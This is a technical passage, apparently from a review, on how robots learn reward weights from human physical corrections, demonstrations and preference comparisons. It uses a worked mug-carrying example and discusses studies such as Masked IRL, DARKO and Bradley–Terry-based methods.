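Suppose a learner treats the intended path of the running example, with Φ(ξ_H) = (0.6, 0.4), as a demonstration chosen from all three paths. At θ̂ = (0, 0) the paths are equally likely, so the expected feature count is the average of (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.9), or about (0.533, 0.533). For maximum-margin planning, this example uses made-up losses of 0.3 for the planned path and 0.6 for the close path, which is less like the demonstration. All rewards are zero at the start, so the close path has the highest sum of reward and loss.

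| Rule | Subtracted from (0.6, 0.4) | Difference | Weights after one step (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push rule | Planned path, (0.2, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.05) |
| Maximum entropy | Average path, (0.533, 0.533) | (0.067, −0.133) | (0.033, −0.067) |
| Maximum margin | Close path, (0.8, 0.9) | (−0.2, −0.5) | (−0.1, −0.25) |

The weight on closeness to the person rises under the push rule but falls under both batch rules, because the batch rules also take into account the close path, which runs right beside the person. Someone who could have chosen that path but didn't presumably had a reason. If only the planned and intended paths were available, the average would be (0.4, 0.35) and the maximum-entropy difference would be (0.2, 0.05), which points in the same direction as the push rule's update.

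Batch learners keep adjusting the weights after the first step. With the prior used to derive the push rule, the maximum-entropy fit converges to about (0.034, −0.065). The smallest weights that satisfy both margins are about (1.17, −1.67). With either set of weights, the robot takes the intended path, whereas with the weights from the push rule's update, it takes the close path.

In this example the push rule is more accurate, since the person's real weight on closeness to themselves is zero and the close path is the best one for them. They stopped at the intended path because pushing further takes effort. Treating the correction as a demonstration leaves out that effort, so stopping there looks like a dislike of the close path. But if the person had guided the arm from the start, with all three paths equally easy, avoiding the close path would have been weak evidence that they disliked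 it, and the push rule would have ignored that evidence.

### What one planned path saves and loses

For a robot arm, the push rule takes far less computation than the forward and backward passes. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, and dividing each into only ten values would give the passes 10¹⁴ states to cover. The push rule needs only the planned path, which the robot has to compute anyway to move. Learning then takes little more computation than a subtraction, although the robot still has to replan afterwards.

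Replacing the average with one path is a good approximation when that path has nearly all the probability. At θ̂ = (0.2, 0.05), the close path is the best of the three. If β = 50, the expected feature count is about (0.79, 0.88), close to that path's own (0.8, 0.9). If β = 1, it is (0.55, 0.55), which isn't close to the count of any of the three paths. In this example, the approximation is worst at the first push, when the robot has the least information about the weights. At that point θ̂ = (0, 0), so the paths tie at every value of β and the planned path is an arbitrary choice among them. The effort penalty in the push model helps somewhat, because it makes paths far from the planned one less likely.

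Under maximum entropy, the step also shrinks as the model's expected features approach the demonstrated ones. Repeated evidence therefore changes the weights less each time, whereas the push rule has no such reduction.

Modelling whole paths has an advantage over the action-by-action model from which the push rule's derivation began, because it gives equally good routes equal probability. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, purely because of where the roads divide. The whole-path model gives each route a third. On the taxi data, the action-by-action model matched at most 77.7 per cent of the distance, so the practical difference was small, though statistically significant.

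### Demonstrations and corrections as data

Demonstrations and corrections can involve the same physical act. Losey and colleagues note that people can give demonstrations by guiding a passive arm along the path they want. Such a demonstration covers the whole task, and all of it counts as evidence, including the parts the person paid no attention to. If they hold the cup slightly tilted throughout, a batch learner may infer that they prefer it tilted. In a correction, a tilt that was already in the robot's plan appears in both ξ_R and ξ_H and cancels out. However, the robot has to fill in most of the corrected path itself.

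Demonstrations also don't depend on the robot's current reward weights, so a designer can store them, add a feature later and fit the weights again. Corrections cluster around one robot's mistakes, and people stop giving them once its behaviour is tolerable, so a weight that happened to start out right may receive none. Reusing corrections requires storing the robot's planned path with each one, because what a push implies about the reward depends on what the robot was doing.

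For the same reason, the order of corrections matters. When an accidental upward bump came before the first correct push, the weights ended at (0, 0). If the push comes first, the robot is already on the close path when the bump happens. If the bump then lifts the mug to the intended path, the feature difference is (−0.2, −0.5), and the weights end at (0.1, −0.2). A batch learner that fits a fixed set of demonstrations gets the same answer regardless of their order.

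In online learning, a person watches the robot and decides whether to intervene, so not intervening also gives information about the reward. Stored demonstrations lack this information because nobody was watching a robot and deciding whether to object. Only methods that model when people intervene benefit from it, and the push rule does not model this.

The two methods also differ in when the person puts in effort and when they benefit. With a full demonstration, the person has to do the whole task once before the robot helps with the next one. A correction can improve the task in progress and takes effort only where the robot goes wrong, but somebody has to keep watching.

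### What both methods leave undetermined

Suppose the person always demonstrates the close path. That path is best under the true weights, (0.5, 0), but also under (5, 0) and under (0, 0.5), the weights of someone who wants the mug within reach and doesn't care about its height. Even weights of zero fit, because then every path ties. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall Stuart Russell's 1998 observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward.

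A learner therefore needs a way to choose among the rewards that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the classical algorithm selected one with a maximum-margin criterion, and cites later work on how much performance can be lost in a new environment because of such a choice. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), margin methods bias the learned reward, while maximum entropy adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the data. Maximum entropy is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't add evidence about what the person wants.

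Mistakes add evidence about the weights. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and the true weights would choose the planned, intended and close paths about 28, 34 and 38 per cent of the time. Only one pair of weights produces those proportions, so with enough demonstrations a maximum-entropy fit would recover the true weights, (0.5, 0), including their magnitude. A person who always chooses the best path reveals much less. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that perfectly greedy behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much.

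Even the noisy data determine only the product of β and θ, and the fit recovers the size of θ because it assumes that β is 1. Fixing the weight on path length, as Losey and colleagues do, at least means the other weights can be read relative to it.

Another ambiguity remains even when β is known. The reward could include a bonus for any distance the mug moves towards its destination and an equal penalty for any distance it moves away. These add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, which is the same for every path from the cabinet to the table, so they don't affect which path is best. This is an example of potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a fixed environment, rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations that optimal behaviour has no chance of reaching.

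A push can't reveal a shaping term either, because the deformation keeps the endpoints fixed, so the term cancels from ΔΦ. Robots with two or three hand-picked features mostly avoid this problem, since a shaping term only matters if some weighting of those features can produce it. The problem is greater for neural-network rewards, which can represent many more shaping terms.

Seeing an error corrected can still rule out some rewards that a perfect demonstration allows. For example, the weights (−0.3, 0.6) favour a high mug close to the person. The close path is still the best of the three under these weights, so repeated demonstrations of it would never exclude them. But they also give the planned path a reward of 0.12 and the intended path only 0.06, which contradicts the original push. A demonstration of the best path shows only that it is better than the others, while a push can show which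 of two worse paths the person prefers. The robot's mistakes also take it to places that a good demonstrator avoids, such as the space above a laptop, where a person can then express a preference.

The demonstration and the push together still don't fully determine the weights, because (0, 0.5) and (5, 0) both agree with them. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant, if the person chooses noisily in the way the theory assumes. Pushes during one trip to one table all come from the same environment. A robot that kept its weights and worked in several rooms would have a better chance of distinguishing a person with the first set of weights from a person with the second, whether it learned from pushes or demonstrations.

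### Processing demonstrations as a stream

A learner can also update after each demonstration without anyone correcting it. *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2016) describes DARKO, which predicts where a person wearing a camera is going. It divides the video into episodes that end when the person stops walking. After each episode, it takes one maximum-entropy step, changing the weights in proportion to the episode's feature counts minus the expected counts.

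DARKO computes the full expectation that the push rule omits. This is practical because its states are a fairly small set of positions, held objects and previous locations, and because it updates only between episodes, which last 21.4 seconds on average. The data covered about 200 activities in five places, which included homes, offices and laboratories. Rhinehart and Kitani compared DARKO's successive weights with a batch maximum-entropy fit that used all the episodes from the start. DARKO's average extra loss relative to the batch fit approached zero, as their regret bound predicted. In all five places, DARKO also gave the true destination a higher average probability than the alternative forecasting methods did.

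The result shows that learning from streaming data need not reduce accuracy much in the long run. It doesn't show that learning from corrections works equally well, because DARKO's predictions had no effect on where the person walked. With corrections, the learner's mistakes affect the data it receives next.

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this arrangement as incremental IRL. Each session takes the previous reward estimate and the demonstrations that have arrived since, and produces a new estimate. Their own maximum-entropy method also keeps a running average of the feature counts. If n old demonstrations average Φ_old and m new ones average Φ_new, the combined average is

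(nΦ_old + mΦ_new) / (n + m).

The learner can then discard the old demonstrations, though each session may still involve many optimisation steps. In a test, a simulated robot watched a patrol from a fixed position and had to slip past unseen. Part of the patrol route was out of sight, so the method filled in the hidden stretches with the movements its current weights made likely. The method learned about as well as the batch version in much less time, and ran out of time on fewer attempts.

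When nothing is hidden, the running average equals the batch average, and the order of the data doesn't matter. When some stretches are hidden, the stored average includes guesses made under earlier weights, so the result depends slightly on order. Arora and colleagues also describe an earlier method that is closer to the push rule. It updates the reward after every action, using the difference in value between that action and the one it predicted as best.

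### Masked IRL

Recent batch methods focus more on identifying which parts of a demonstration matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with sentences such as "Stay away from the laptop". Its reward is a neural network that takes the sentence and 19 numbers describing the scene, including the positions of the gripper, laptop and person. Training uses a maximum-entropy objective and approximates its expectation with sampled paths.

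For each sentence, a language model produces a mask marking which of the 19 numbers are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises any resulting change in the reward. This is gentler than deleting the irrelevant numbers, which matters because the language model makes mistakes. With the language model's masks, deletion performed poorly, generally more so as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still helped.

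If the person only says "Stay away", Masked IRL uses another language model to compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same endpoints and suggest what the person was avoiding. Across six simple preferences, the suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. The shortest path is a baseline that reveals the intended change, like the planned path in the push rule. A robot that learns from corrections gets this baseline from its own plan, but Masked IRL has to construct one.

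In simulation, an earlier method that used language without masks needed on average 4.7 times as much data to perform as well as Masked IRL. Two experts then gave all 1,200 demonstrations on a real Franka arm, 24 for each of 50 preferences. With masks from the language model, Masked IRL's regret was 44.8 per cent lower than the earlier method's, and with perfect masks it was 59.4 per cent lower. The regret test used each reward to choose from a fixed set of recorded paths instead of planning a new one. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the method ranks behaviour than of how a robot would move with the learned reward, since a planner could find and exploit the reward's errors.

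### The same pushes as a correction or a demonstration

In their grocery-bag study, Li and colleagues analysed the same pushes in different ways, which allows a fairly direct comparison. One learner waited for the final path and used it much as a batch learner would use a demonstration. It did better than a learner that treated each push as independent, but worse than one that considered the whole sequence. The independent learner sometimes assigned the right reward a high probability at first, then a lower one as more pushes arrived.

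So waiting worked better than misreading every push, but a better model of the pushes helped more and still let the robot learn during the task. Waiting did little harm in the single-robot simulation because people could correct that path almost perfectly. In the two-arm task, the bag was in the right place for some stretches of the final path and had the right shape for others.

The final-path learner was not quite ordinary IRL, though, because its formula still penalised distance from the robot's original plan, and its data came from people repairing that plan one arm at a time. A person who guided both arms from the beginning might have produced a more informative path. The feature-trace experiments by Bobu and colleagues included whole demonstrations, but the robot used the traces to learn a feature it lacked, so we can't tell from the result how much of their method's advantage came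 from the push.

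## How interventions differ from preference comparisons

Batch inverse reinforcement learning compares a demonstrated path with every path the person could have taken. In a preference comparison, the person says which of just two paths is better. A push can be interpreted as a similar comparison, in which the person prefers the intended path ξ_H to the planned path ξ_R. Several recent methods use this interpretation, which simplifies learning but leaves out part of what a push conveys.

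### The Bradley–Terry update

The usual model of a comparison is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)))).

This is Boltzmann-rational choice with two options.

To learn from an answer, the robot changes θ̂ to make that answer more probable. Write ΔΦ for Φ(A) − Φ(B) and z for βθ·ΔΦ, so that log P = −log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of this with respect to z is e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which equals 1 − P, and z changes with θ at the rate βΔΦ. One gradient step is therefore

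θ̂ ← θ̂ + αβ(1 − P)ΔΦ.

Now suppose the robot treats the first push of the running example as the answer "ξ_H is preferred to ξ_R". At θ̂ = (0, 0) the two paths tie, so P is one half. With α = 0.5 and β = 1,

θ̂ = (0, 0) + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × (0.4, 0.1) = (0.1, 0.025).

The direction is the same as under the push rule and the step is half as long. (It is also the maximum-entropy step for a choice set that contains only these two paths.)

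The push rule and Bradley–Terry give different updates because their likelihoods have different denominators. Ignoring effort, the push rule's approximate likelihood is exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H)) divided by exp(θ·Φ(ξ_R)), which exceeds 1 whenever θ assigns a higher reward to the intended path, ξ_H. With β = 1, Bradley–Terry has the same numerator but adds exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H)) to the denominator. This keeps the likelihood below 1, and the update step shrinks as the preference becomes more probable under θ̂.

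How fast it shrinks depends on β. The table shows what happens when the robot receives the same correction ten times against the same planned path. The last row uses a smaller α so that its first step matches the first step in the row above.

| Rule | Weights after one correction | Weights after ten | Tenth step as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push rule, α = 0.5 | (0.2, 0.05) | (2.0, 0.5) | 100% |
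| Comparison, β = 1, α = 0.5 | (0.1, 0.025) | (0.91, 0.23) | 83% |
| Comparison, β = 10, α = 0.05 | (0.1, 0.025) | (0.49, 0.12) | 24% |

The comparison rule slows the overshoot but doesn't stop it. An eleventh correction would raise the weights again, and without a prior they would keep growing, though more and more slowly. The answer "lower is better" provides no evidence that the weight on height is moderate.

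The comparison rule does have a resting point when some corrections are mistaken. Suppose one correction in ten goes the wrong way, with ΔΦ = (−0.4, −0.1). Under the push rule, the weights still move a net eight steps for every ten corrections and never settle. Under the comparison rule, they hover around the point where the model predicts the intended path 90 per cent of the time, which for β = 10 means weights of about (0.52, 0.13). At that point, a wrong correction moves the weights nine times as far as a right one, because the model gives it a probability of 10 per cent rather than 90. A robot that learns from comparisons can therefore change its behaviour sharply after a single mistaken correction, even though it is steadier in the long run. The second weight, 0.13, still reflects the person's habit of dragging the mug inwards.

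### Who chooses the question

In preference learning, the robot usually decides which two paths to show. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the robot compose both paths, subject to the vehicle's dynamics and the movements of others around it. In a driving domain, this method learned the desired reward function faster than choosing pairs passively or choosing them without composing new paths.

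Their robot chooses questions by volume removal. It assigns a probability to each possible θ. When the person answers a question, the robot multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer under that θ, so the total falls below 1. The robot picks the pair of paths for which it expects the total to fall furthest.

This example uses the two candidates from the earlier discussion of sequences, the true weights (0.5, 0) and the rival (0.5, 0.5), with β = 10. A person with the true weights prefers the intended path to the planned one 88 per cent of the time, and a person with the rival weights does so 92 per cent of the time, so the answer does little to distinguish the candidates. The robot could instead show a low path far from the person, with Φ = (0.8, 0.1), and a higher one right beside them, with Φ = (0.6, 0.9). A person with the true weights would choose the first path 73 per cent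 of the time, and a person with the rival weights only 5 per cent. If the candidates start out equally likely, the expected information is about 0.41 bits for this question and 0.004 bits for the original one.

Volume removal can favor uninformative questions. If the robot shows two identical paths, every θ gives each answer a probability of one half. Either answer then halves the total, which is the largest expected fall possible with two options, but the robot learns nothing because the candidates keep their proportions. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for preference learning, notes that volume removal often presents very similar paths.

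Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of a car asking whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of speeds in half, but nobody can answer it. They instead choose questions by information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. This favours questions for which different candidate weights predict different answers, each with high confidence.

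Researchers have changed the questions in other ways. Some let people answer "About Equal". Finding the best pair takes time, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) proposes generating several questions at once. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about the features. In a laboratory study of driving style, these questions produced a reward significantly closer to people's preferences.

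A person who intervenes chooses both when to correct the robot and what it should do instead. They are trying to fix the mug's height, not to help the robot distinguish (0.5, 0) from (0.5, 0.5), so their push may score poorly on the criterion the robot uses to select comparison queries. But they can also correct behavior that the robot would never have asked about. A robot without a laptop feature can generate queries about height and closeness to the person, but its criterion will not lead it to ask about the laptop.

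### Effort, safety and selection

Comparing two 15-second paths takes a person at least half a minute, and Bıyık and colleagues point out that the answer provides at most one bit. A push may last only a second, although the person has to watch the robot to give it. In principle, a push can also provide more than one bit, because the person picks ξ_H from a continuous range of paths, but only if the learner models the paths they didn't pick.

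A robot that learns from preference comparisons can show both paths on a screen before it moves, so it never has to carry out a terrible one. Someone correcting a real arm is standing beside a machine whose reward is wrong. Comparisons may lose this safety advantage if the robot physically performs both paths, because a good question often includes a path that is bad under one of the candidate rewards. A robot that follows the push rule never tries a path just to see how the person reacts.

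Corrections and comparisons are also biased samples, in different ways. People correct the robot where it went wrong and they cared enough to act, while the robot asks for comparisons where its model is uncertain, whether or not the person cares.

When a person answers a preference question, they can choose either path, but a learner that turns corrections into comparisons always records the corrected path as preferred. The only sign of a bad correction is therefore that it contradicts other corrections, if there are any about the same thing.

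Bıyık and colleagues combine passive and active data by collecting demonstrations first and then asking the person questions. They prove that this order maximises the information gained, because the demonstrations let the robot ask better questions. Their robot stops asking once the expected information no longer justifies the person's time. With corrections, the person decides when to stop, usually by accepting the remaining faults.

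### Comparing human input with nearby alternatives

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, turn all three kinds of input into comparisons. Their reward is a neural network that scores each state, so the robot doesn't need a list of features. To generate alternatives, it adds smooth random deformations to a path the person has given. It then trains the network with the Bradley–Terry formula, with β = 1, on these pairs:

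- a demonstration beats deformed copies of itself;
- a correction beats the stretch of the robot's path that it replaced, and also beats deformed copies of itself;
- the path that the person preferred beats the one they rejected, and nothing more.

The robot trains three such networks from different starting points. To choose a question, it looks for two paths that the networks confidently rank in different orders. After each new input, it retrains all three networks and plans the path with the highest average score, so it learns between attempts rather than during one.

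The second claim about corrections, that they are better than deformed copies of themselves, is much stronger than the claim that they improve on the earlier path. In the running example, a path slightly lower than the intended one, with Φ = (0.65, 0.4), has a reward of 0.325 under θ*, compared with 0.30 for the intended path. The person stopped pushing there because pushing takes effort, but the training treats their stopping point as the best height. With a linear reward, upward and downward deformations would largely cancel out, but a neural network can learn a reward that peaks at that height.

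In simulation, a Franka Emika arm received six inputs from each of 15 simulated people. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences led to significantly lower regret than six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. This mix did about as well as a Bayesian learner given all the right features (p = 0.548).

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person used four learning algorithms and gave each one six inputs. Mehta and Losey's method had significantly lower regret than all three alternatives on the second task. On the other two tasks, it beat the two alternatives that train with reinforcement learning, but not plain imitation. Participants also thought it had learned the task better (F(3,42) = 11.982, p < 0.05).

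The study provides stronger evidence for the whole system than for comparisons in particular, because the alternatives received different inputs (either six demonstrations or two demonstrations and four preferences). Two of them also took over 15 minutes per session instead of about ten.

Another set of simulations is more informative about reward weights because it includes methods that depend on a feature list. Ten simulated people gave a robot arm one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot had all the relevant features, the coactive push rule matched Mehta and Losey's network on two tasks and beat it on the third. When one feature was missing, the network did better on two tasks and no worse on the other.

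Comparisons failed in the same way. In a test with 500 simulated people, the method of Bıyık and colleagues received one demonstration and then ten answers to questions it had selected. It beat the network when it had all three features, but when one was missing, its paths got worse with more questions because it interpreted every answer using only the features it had. Choosing the questions carefully did not prevent this, and the person had no way to tell the robot that it was asking about the wrong things.

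### Spreading one takeover over the next half-second

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses comparisons to train a policy without estimating a reward. Suppose a simulated car is drifting towards an obstacle. The system predicts where the car will go over the next ten steps, about one second, if it repeats its current action a_R, and draws this path on the screen. If the person sees a crash coming, they take over with an action a_H.

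Ordinary imitation would learn only that a_H is right where the car is now. This is a place the person judged safe enough to start a recovery from, while the dangerous places lie further along the predicted path. Cai and colleagues therefore assume that a_H would also beat a_R in each of the next L predicted states, and store one comparison for each. The training loss for a comparison in state x is

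−log σ(β log π(a_H | x) − β log π(a_R | x)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and π(a | x) is the probability that the policy chooses a. This is Bradley–Terry with log π in place of the reward. A second loss imitates the person's actions in the states where they actually took them.

The designer has to choose an L large enough for the comparisons to reach the dangerous states, but small enough that the person would still take the same action in all the states compared. For example, a person who steers hard left just before an obstacle would not do so once the car is beside it. Cai and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall by two errors: the mismatch between the stored states and those the policy visits, and the inaccuracy of the labels. Increasing L reduces the first error but increases the second. In the driving tests, L = 4 (less than half a second) worked best. Zhang and Dragan faced much the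 same choice when they decided how far a corrected waypoint should move its neighbours.

After 10,000 steps of training with a human supervising, the policy completed 76 per cent of test drives. The best alternative, which learns a substitute value function from interventions, completed 46 per cent. The human also drove less, for 29 per cent of the steps compared with 49 per cent.

In tests with a neural network as the supervisor, the full method succeeded on 81 per cent of drives, compared with 42 per cent for imitation alone and 4 per cent for comparisons alone. The comparisons therefore improved the results of imitation but couldn't replace it. Replacing the rejected actions with random ones reduced success to 38 per cent, so the robot's own mistakes were an important part of the data.

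All of these experiments took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the person's action is correct. Like other methods that train a policy, it learns no reward weights that could be reused in another room.

### Pairs from before and after a correction

Wang takes comparisons from both before and after a person intervenes. The pairs from after the intervention compare the correction with what the robot would have done from the same state. One version of the method treats the whole corrected stretch as preferable to the whole planned one. Another divides both stretches into 30 matched moments and treats the corrected moment as preferable in each pair.

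The pairs from before the intervention compare different moments of the robot's own behaviour. If the person's opinion of the robot sank until they stepped in, each moment was better than the next. A more elaborate version lets the value rise to a peak before it falls, and estimates when the peak occurred. For all the pairs, the method uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of the very similarly shaped Bradley–Terry curve.

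The 876 corrections come from the block-placing study with 120 people that Wang and colleagues used to analyse timing. The learned values were tested indirectly in two ways, by inferring the goal of a correction and by predicting how soon one would come. The figures below are from the runs used to choose between versions, and lower is better in both columns.

| Pairs used for training | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the correction |
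|---|---|---|
| After: whole stretches | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: matched moments | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The after-pairs were best for inferring goals and the before-pairs were best for forecasts, as one would expect. But the before-pairs also inferred goals well, and in the final comparison they differed little from the after-pairs. A combination of the two did well on both tests but did not significantly beat the better single source on either. The combination also did well on people whose corrections were not in the training data.

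The steady decline also predicted corrections better than the peak did. This is a little surprising because *Q-OIL* found that people step in when progress stalls, which suggests that value had been rising beforehand.

The weighted sum of features did badly, which is the most relevant result for a robot with reward weights. With matched moments, the weighted sum's error in inferring the goal was 1.574, more than 20 times that of a small neural network trained on the same features. These features describe how a motion looks to an observer, so the result does not apply directly to height and tilt, but it suggests that people's judgements of a moving arm are not a simple sum of features.

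The training also relied on the true goal of each correction, which the researchers knew because they had set the task. It adjusted the value function until the pairs pointed to that goal. A robot in someone's kitchen would need another source for this information. No robot has yet acted on the learned values, so it is not known whether they would reduce the need for corrections.

### Is a correction just a comparison?

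The argument for treating a correction as a comparison is that, like coactive learning, it assumes only that the person improved on the robot's path. This assumption can hold even when the person takes over late and recovers only acceptably. Wang's after-pairs, for example, compare the recovery with the robot's planned continuation and assume only that the recovery was better.

However, a person answering a question gets the alternative for free, and a person correcting a robot has to make it. Suppose that the first push in the running example costs as much effort as 0.15 units of reward. A sensible person then pushes only if

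0.4θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ > 0.15,

whereas a free comparison would show only that the left side is above zero. The stronger inequality rules out (0.2, 0.05), the push rule's own estimate after that push. Someone with those weights would gain 0.085 by pushing, which isn't worth the trouble, and would let the mug go by. The true weights, (0.5, 0), give 0.2 and pass. Effort therefore says something about the size of the weights that a perfectly consistent answer to a free question cannot.

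It also makes the absence of an intervention ambiguous. If the person leaves the robot alone, the planned path may be the best one or less than 0.15 below the best they could achieve. A learner that stored "planned path preferred" every time nobody pushed would gradually learn weights that favor its small faults. MILE's threshold c is one way to avoid this.

The corrected path is also one of many that the person could have made. Comparing it only with the robot's original path ignores the others. Mehta and Losey include some of them by deforming the corrected path and assuming that the person's choice was better than the deformed copies. That assumption may hold for a careful demonstration, but it is doubtful for a push that stopped when the person's arm got tired, and more so for a hurried recovery. Accounting for the effort each path takes would be more accurate, but the learner would then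 have to know how hard each path is for that person, which depends on how strong or frail they are.

Corrections can also be unreliable as comparisons. At the error rates found in *Q-OIL*, a learner that always labelled the human's choice as better would mislabel between 30 and 48 per cent of the pairs. A low β would make it learn less from each pair, but it would still learn the wrong reward if the errors were all biased in the same direction.

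Perhaps the biggest difference is that someone answering a preference query has watched both paths to the end, while someone pushing a robot's arm has seen neither in full. The push interrupts the planned path, and the robot makes up most of the corrected path by spreading the push along it. The robot then records that the person prefers the corrected path to the planned one. To get a real comparison, it could play both paths on a screen after the task and ask which was better, which would take the person another half-minute.

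## What these methods assume about human rationality

A robot can learn from a push, a demonstration or a comparison only if it has a model of how people with different reward weights would behave. Most methods so far model people as Boltzmann-rational, but differ in the options they assume the person had. Jeon and colleagues call the general form reward-rational choice. Besides the rationality parameter β, it needs a choice set and a grounding, a rule that assigns a trajectory to each option. A push or a button press has no reward of its own, so the robot evaluates the trajectory that the grounding assigns to it.

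### One formula with different choice sets

Write r(ξ) for θ·Φ(ξ). The four main kinds of input then have these probabilities:

| Input | Choice set | Probability of the observed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration ξ_D | Every trajectory ξ | exp(β r(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ)) |
| Correction that displaces the arm by Δq | Every displacement Δq′ | exp(β r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq′)) |
| Comparison won by ξ₁ | The two paths shown, ξ₁ and ξ₂ | exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))] |
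| Stop | Stopping the robot or doing nothing | exp(β r(ξ_stop)) / [exp(β r(ξ_stop)) + exp(β r(ξ_R))] |

The path ξ_stop follows the plan until the stop and then remains at that position. The formula for corrections omits the effort penalty used to derive the push rule, so a long push is penalized no more for effort than a short one.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming only that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Among all the choice distributions with this average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the least information beyond that assumption. A larger ε gives a lower β. For the three paths of the running example and the true weights, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of about 0.12, and β = 10 to about 0.04.

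The formula doesn't determine the choice set, and researchers have used different ones for the same act. For a correction, Jeon and colleagues use all the local displacements the person could have caused, but they also describe a version with just two options, the original path and the improved one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) allows any change to the path. For a stop, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, let the person end the episode at any moment. If the robot loses a little reward every second, it keeps losing reward when a stop freezes it but not when a stop ends the episode, so the same stop can support different weights.

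The robot's inference can depend more on the choice set, the paths it assumes the person could have chosen, than on the push itself. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the true weights, (0.5, 0), and the rival weights, (0.5, 0.5), and β = 10. If it treats the first push as a choice between the planned and intended paths, the probability of the true weights falls only from 50 to 49 per cent. If it assumes the person could also have pushed the mug onto the close path, the probability rises to 90 per cent, because someone with the rival weights would almost certainly have done so.

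### Why choices cannot separate β from the length of θ

In all four formulas, β and θ appear only as the product βθ. Multiply θ by any positive number k and divide β by k, and the exponent is unchanged:

(β/k) · (kθ)·Φ(ξ) = β θ·Φ(ξ).

Every choice probability therefore stays the same, whatever the choice set. A person with weights (0.5, 0) and β = 10 chooses the intended path over the planned one 88 per cent of the time, and so does a person with weights (5, 0) and β = 1. Observing more choices cannot show whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

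This ambiguity often does no harm, because the best path depends only on the weights' relative sizes. It matters when the robot must compare the weights with a quantity whose scale is already fixed, such as a path-length weight or the penalty for interrupting the person with a question. Such a quantity can also resolve the ambiguity, as the penalty for effort does if the robot knows it. When someone gives several kinds of input, the robot can also learn the ratios between their β values, since θ is the same for all of them.

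Ghosal and colleagues measure β directly. They give people a known reward, ask them to act on it, and choose the β that makes their choices most probable. In the running example, a designer could ask someone to prefer low paths and write this down as the weights (0.5, 0). If the person picks the intended path over the planned one in 88 of 100 comparisons, the estimate is

β̂ = ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 0.2 ≈ 10.

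If the designer had written the same request as (5, 0), the estimate would have been 1. Calibration therefore measures how reliable people are relative to a scale the designer chose.

### The assumptions one at a time

Most methods that learn from pushes assume that each push is intentional. The push rule treats an accidental bump as intentional, and a Bayesian learner with a high β can change its estimate of the weights even more. At β = 50, a person with the true weights would choose the planned path over the intended one about once in 22,000 choices, so one bump in that direction almost rules out those weights. If the robot allows a 10 per cent chance that a push is meaningless and equally likely to favour either path, the same bump has a probability of about 5 per cent under the true weights, which therefore remain plausible. Confidence-weighted updates also allow for noise in a similar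 way.

Maximum-entropy IRL, preference learning, MILE and the derivation of the push rule all assume that people are more likely to make better corrections than worse ones. Coactive learning and the directional method need only weaker versions of this assumption. If people's errors follow a pattern, such as the habit of dragging the mug inwards, a Boltzmann model fits the pattern as if it were a preference.

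Some methods also require an assumption about how people trade effort against reward. In the one-dimensional example from the derivation of the push rule, a person with weight θ on closeness to the table pushes until closeness has risen by θ/(2λ), where λ sets the penalty on effort. With λ = 0.5, a person with a weight of 0.4 pushes by 0.4. A frail person with λ = 1 and a weight of 0.8 pushes just as far, so a robot that assumes λ = 0.5 will infer half their true weight. The final push rule contains no λ, so it does not make this inference, but it still takes smaller steps for people who push less far.

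Assuming that inputs are independent lets the robot multiply their probabilities, but it becomes overconfident if they are one opinion measured repeatedly. For the true and rival weights discussed earlier, with all three paths available and β = 1, one choice of the intended path makes the true weights 52 per cent likely. Treating ten sensor readings of that one push as ten choices raises the figure to 71 per cent. Independence can also fail without repetition, as the grocery-bag task of Li and colleagues showed.

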